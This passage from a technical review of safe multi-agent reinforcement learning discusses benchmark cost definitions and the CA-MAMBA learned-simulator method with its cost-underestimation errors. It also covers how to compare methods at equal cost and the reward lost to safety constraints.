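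| Observations | Late, noisy or deliberately altered readings | Cost, even if reward stays the same |
| One agent disabled | A robot stops in the aisle or keeps its last speed | Whether the others stay safe and can still deliver |

Random noise alone is not enough for the observation test, because Zhu and colleagues found weaknesses that only carefully chosen errors revealed.

In simulation, a disabled robot should stay in the aisle instead of disappearing. Some faults are harmful only in combination, so the tester should also disable robots in pairs. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so running 299 episodes per pair takes 13,455 episodes. That is feasible in simulation but rarely on a warehouse floor, where the tester would have to test only the pairs that work closest together.

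### What the main benchmarks measure

Most comparisons of safe training methods use a few public sets of simulated tasks. The table shows when a step has a cost.

| Tasks | What the agents control | When a step has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, ant | Joints of one walking robot | The robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has fallen over |
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, half-cheetah | Joints of one or two running robots | The robot is within 9 metres of a moving bomb |
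| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | Joints of one or two robot arms | The gripper is within 2 centimetres of the table, or a peg enters a forbidden area |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed tasks | Joints of one robot | The robot exceeds a speed limit |
| Safety-Gymnasium, hand tasks | Two robot hands | A forefinger joint bends outside its permitted range |

Gu and colleagues introduced the first two suites with MACPO. Their later review of safe reinforcement learning presents Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym as a third suite from the same developers. The hand tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) also run on the Isaac Gym simulator. One hand throws a ball and the other catches it. Bending the forefinger too far incurs a safety cost, while dropping the ball only lowers the reward.

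All these costs are 1 or 0 per step, so they measure how long a violation lasts, not how severe it is. A robot that spends ten steps just inside the edge of a forbidden zone has a higher cost than one that crashes into the centre and leaves after five.

A more serious limitation is that many of the agents are parts of a single robot. The eight-agent ant has the same body as the two-agent ant, with its joints divided among more agents. Adding agents makes coordination harder but adds no bodies that could collide. In a warehouse, by contrast, going from two robots to eight raises the number of pairs that could collide from 1 to 28.

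The joints also can't separate, lose sight of one another or block an aisle. If one agent fails, the ant has a limp leg, whereas a failed vehicle is an obstacle for every other vehicle. Good results on these robots are therefore evidence about controlling a body with many joints, but much weaker evidence about vehicles or drones. The peg task with two agents and two arms is closer to those cases, since each agent presumably controls a whole arm.

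In some tasks, each agent controls a separate body. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses simulated warehouse robots, trains and a line of cars, among others. Someone testing vehicles should give more weight to results on such tasks, even if they come from smaller studies.

### Training in a learned simulator

Training on real machines is slow, and every episode can cause an accident. Shmueli and Shperberg move most of the training into a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Their method, CA-MAMBA, repeats four steps:

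1. The team completes an episode in the actual environment, and the program stores it.
2. The simulator trains on the stored episodes to predict the agents' next observations, their reward and each agent's cost.
3. Starting from stored situations, the simulator generates sequences of 14 steps. The policies train on these with PPO and a multiplier on cost, much as in MAPPO-Lagrangian.
4. The program adjusts the multiplier using the cost of the actual episode, not the simulated cost.

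In the experiments, the "actual" environment was itself a standard simulation. Some tasks were StarCraft battles, where the cost was the number of soldiers lost, plus any survivors if the team failed to defeat the enemy. The other tasks, from Safety-Gymnasium, involved robots with a speed limit.

After 100,000 interactions with the actual environment, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on 23 of 24 combinations of a battle and a cost limit, and it won more often on 22. MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions to match both CA-MAMBA's cost and its win rate. With 50 times as many, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both measures in 18 of the 24 combinations.

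The learned simulator saves interactions but not computing time. In a battle between two groups of eight soldiers, CA-MAMBA took about 16 hours to run 100,000 interactions, while MAPPO-Lagrangian completed a million in about 6 hours. A learned simulator therefore makes most sense when each real episode is expensive or dangerous.

### Fewer interactions but not safer ones

Whether CA-MAMBA also reduces violations depends on whether they are counted over all of training or per interaction. On a simulated ant controlled by two agents, with a cost limit of 25 per episode, CA-MAMBA accumulated a total cost of about 23,000 over one million interactions. MACPO accumulated about 93,000 over ten million and still ended with less reward. CA-MAMBA therefore did much less damage while learning a good policy, although its average cost per interaction was higher.

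However, MACPO had the lower total cost over the same first million interactions and almost never exceeded the limit. CA-MAMBA exceeded it by a total of 14,500, mostly between 600,000 and 900,000 interactions, while its multiplier was still rising. At 800,000 interactions, its average cost was 83 per episode.

The total alone would not have shown this. If every episode lasted the full 1,000 steps, a total of 23,000 would average 23 per episode, which is within the limit. A tester should therefore add up the excess from each episode that goes over the limit, without subtracting the unused allowance from episodes that stay under it.

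### What simulator errors do to safety

A policy that looks safe in the learned simulator can be unsafe outside it. Shmueli and Shperberg compared simulated and actual costs over 14 steps in 18 training runs, and the simulator underestimated the cost in 17. With the standard multiplier, the simulated cost was about a third below the actual cost on both tasks they examined. If the same error applied to whole episodes, a policy with a simulated cost of 25 would have an actual cost of about 38.

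The error can arise because the simulator wrongly predicts the cost of the current step, or because it wrongly predicts where the team will go next and therefore how much cost will follow. In the StarCraft battle, the error in the current step's cost was under 1% of the actual cost. The error from predicting where the team would go was larger, and it made the predicted future cost too low.

Shmueli and Shperberg also derive a safety margin that would cover both errors, but it is far too large to use. Once the error in the predicted next-state probabilities passes 0.16, the margin exceeds the largest possible error. From their data, they could only establish that the error per agent was below about 0.7.

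This is why CA-MAMBA adjusts its multiplier using actual costs. With simulated costs, the half-cheetah's average cost was 87, against a limit of 25, and only one of three runs met the limit. With actual costs, the average was 16.6.

Costs measured in the actual environment can't correct every error in a learned simulator. Suppose a safe action earns a reward of 0, a dangerous one earns 1 but has a cost of 1, and the simulator wrongly predicts a cost of 0 for both. Violations in the actual environment keep raising the multiplier, but any multiplier times 0 is still 0, so the policy keeps choosing the dangerous action. Before relying on such a simulator, the tester should check whether it predicts the rare steps on which accidents happened. Shmueli and Shperberg have not yet measured whether their simulator predicts the steps on which soldiers are lost.

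### Comparing reward at equal cost

A method that earns more reward may simply be using more of its cost allowance. To compare two methods fairly, the tester trains each with several cost limits, plots the reward against the measured cost, and compares the rewards where the costs are equal. Shmueli and Shperberg's results for the ant with two agents show why this is necessary:

| Method | Cost limit | Interactions | Reward | Measured cost |
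|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA | 25 | 1 million | 1836 | 17.4 |
| CA-MAMBA | 0.2 | 1 million | 2268 | 24.3 |
| CA-MAMBA, faster multiplier | 0.2 | 1 million | 1618 | 4.1 |
| CA-MAMBA, multiplier that also reacts to sudden changes | 0.2 | 1 million | 1289 | 0.9 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 10 million | 1580 | 1.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.2 | 10 million | 1549 | 0.13 |

In the first two rows, CA-MAMBA had a higher cost under the much stricter limit, so the limit is a poor substitute for the measured cost. With a limit of 25, CA-MAMBA got a higher reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian but had twelve times its cost. Linear interpolation between CA-MAMBA's two lowest-cost results gives a reward of about 1340 at a cost of 1.4, compared with 1580 for MAPPO-Lagrangian at that cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore seems better at low cost, if ten times as many interactions are feasible. This is only a rough estimate,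 because each row has three runs with large differences between them.

### Why rankings from different papers cannot be merged

The same policy can pass in one paper and fail in another because the cost limits differ. *Safety-Gymnasium* uses a limit of 25, while *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses 10 for tasks from that benchmark, so a policy with a cost of 17 meets only the first limit. Gu and colleagues used limits for MACPO that ranged from 0.2 for the ant to 30 for the peg task.

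The same cost can also mean different things in different benchmarks. For the ant, a cost of 10 means ten steps near a wall or on the ground in one benchmark, and ten steps above a speed limit in the other. Dividing each cost by its limit, as *Safety-Gymnasium* does, puts the numbers on one scale but doesn't make the harms comparable.

Reward also depends on how an algorithm is implemented. *Safety-Gymnasium* compares several implementations of the same algorithms. On one task with a humanoid robot, constrained policy optimization earned 71% of plain PPO's reward in one implementation and 5% in another, and both met the cost limit. A paper that uses the weaker implementation as its baseline will report a large improvement that another paper can't reproduce.

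The ranking of methods may also change with the length of training, as it did between CA-MAMBA and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Even with the same code, limit and budget for every method, *CRAX* found none that was best on all its tasks, so the tester has to run the candidates on the intended task.

### What safety costs in reward

On speed tasks, safer policies usually earn less reward because going faster earns more. In the six single-agent speed tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO with a multiplier earned between 44% and 72% of the reward that PPO earned without one, and it stayed within the cost limit in five of the six.

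Safety can reduce reward only slightly if the cost limit is loose. With no weight on cost, Shmueli and Shperberg's half-cheetah averaged a reward of about 2617 and a cost of 437. With a cost limit of 25, it averaged a reward of 2527, which is 3% lower. Fixing the multiplier on cost at 1 reduced the cost to about 2 and the reward to about 2030, 22% lower than with no weight on cost. Neither percentage is precise because the runs with no weight on cost varied so much.

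In the StarCraft battle with eight soldiers per side, avoiding losses improved performance, because soldiers that survive can keep fighting:

| Weight on cost | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

Too much weight on safety made the team do worse on both wins and cost. At a weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid combat and never won. Their cost was the highest possible, because survivors count as losses if the enemy is not defeated.

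Some apparent gains from safe training come from comparing different algorithms. In a *Safety-Gymnasium* task where a car pushes a box, TRPO with a multiplier earned 38% more reward than plain PPO and met the cost limit. But PPO with a multiplier earned 54% less than plain PPO there, so the gain probably came from TRPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian's lead over MAPPO on the ant in 2021 may also come from the underlying algorithm, since MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents in turn, as HAPPO does. To measure how much reward is lost to safety, the tester should train the same algorithm with and without the cost limit, using the same code and number of interactions.
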